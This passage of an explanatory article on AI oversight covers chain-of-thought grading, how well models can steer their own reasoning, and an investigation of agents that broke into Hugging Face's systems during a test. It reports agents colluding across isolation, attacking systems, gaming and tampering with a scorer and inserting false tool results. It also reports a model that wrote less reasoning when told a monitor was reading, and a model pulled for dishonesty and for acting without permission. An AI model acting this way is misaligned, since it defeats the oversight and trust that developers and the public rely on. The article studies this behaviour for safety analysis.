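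Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees, and says this evidence removes about 80 per cent of the additional concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He still has doubts about rare statements. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected runs, and the grader lowered the score only in those, this would involve 15 in every million runs. The review gives 150, apparently an arithmetic error. The model might then learn not to mention the goal, while the average measures stayed the same.

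The comparison of graders isn't sensitive enough to rule out a small effect of the reasoning on the grades. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with those that didn't about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. If the two blind graders differ on 3 per cent of runs, a 1 per cent effect could easily go unnoticed. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run may have contained ten trillion tokens. One per cent of the exposed 1.5 per cent would then be 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more training than in almost any published study of how quickly such pressure damages the reasoning.

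OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI tracked, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. This is good evidence about those properties, but rare admissions may disappear at a different rate.

These results are compatible with those of Baker and colleagues. Their penalty targeted admissions of cheating, while OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but apparently made little use of it. Redwood's reviewer thinks there is around a 3 per cent chance that the accident taught the models to suppress mentions of dangerous goals or similar things. He thinks other influences may well matter more. Rewards on outputs can also change the reasoning, and later models may pick up the habits of earlier ones by learning from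 their outputs.

### Models that can control what they write

The value of the reasoning also depends on whether a model can alter it at will. OpenAI measures this by giving models instructions about their reasoning, for example to answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3 per cent of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. In the accompanying study of more than 13 models, most stayed below 10 per cent. Training on programmatic rewards reduced models' control over their reasoning more than tenfold.

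GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases when reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning.

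The result weakens the case for judges that rely on a model's reasoning, because a judge can't read an intention that the model never writes down. However, the model was told to change its reasoning, which isn't the same as hiding something unprompted. The result also makes low counts of misalignment flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, either because it misbehaved less or because the monitors missed more. OpenAI says it is looking at alternatives such as monitoring activations.

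OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* was more optimistic. It found that models which reason for longer are usually easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not meaningfully reduce monitorability on average. Monitorability did decline on some tasks that need little reasoning, where the models wrote less as training went on. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

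### Agents that expected a judge

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the incident. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

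Much of this activity concerned the test's scorer. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Within hours they had a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes the test and believed that a language model would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the shortcut would have worked.

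The agents spent several days trying to make cheating look legitimate. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Some also tried to falsify the record a judge would read. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one deliberately false tool result. The investigators saw only small tests that a reader would easily notice, and they found no original transcript that had been successfully changed afterwards.

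Tool results aren't independent evidence if the agent can interfere with the software that produces them. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, but this wouldn't stop an agent from inserting a false result during the run, as these agents did. A log kept by a system the agent can't reach is safer.

The incident shows that expecting a judge is not enough to deter cheating, at least in agents with impossible tasks. It can't establish that judging whole runs provokes tampering, because there was no comparison group that expected a check on the answer alone. Such agents might have submitted the shortcut and stopped. The runs were also a test rather than training. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but the investigation didn't cover that period.

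The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. This further weakens the findings, and the tests of judges had a similar problem. The investigators also inferred motives from the written reasoning of the agents they studied.

### What the developers keep to themselves

Developers can observe problems that don't appear in small experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company added monitoring of whole runs after a long-running model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. Published experiments with a 7B model and a four-turn limit could not have revealed those failures.

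But the developer decides what outsiders learn. To judge the accidental grading, Redwood's reviewer most needed to know how much reinforcement learning went into GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that figure is commercially sensitive. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on confidential information. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, though the investigators say that they flag any omission important to their conclusions.

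Reports on finished models also rarely isolate the effect of a reward. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A trajectory-level reward is supposed to correct these problems, but successive models can differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the graders were at fault. The second training of GPT-5.4 Instant is a rare case that comes closer to a controlled comparison.

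Outside researchers may soon get a better view of the rewards used in training. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. It will test several claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and it plans a public report on training incentives. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also allow Apollo to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.
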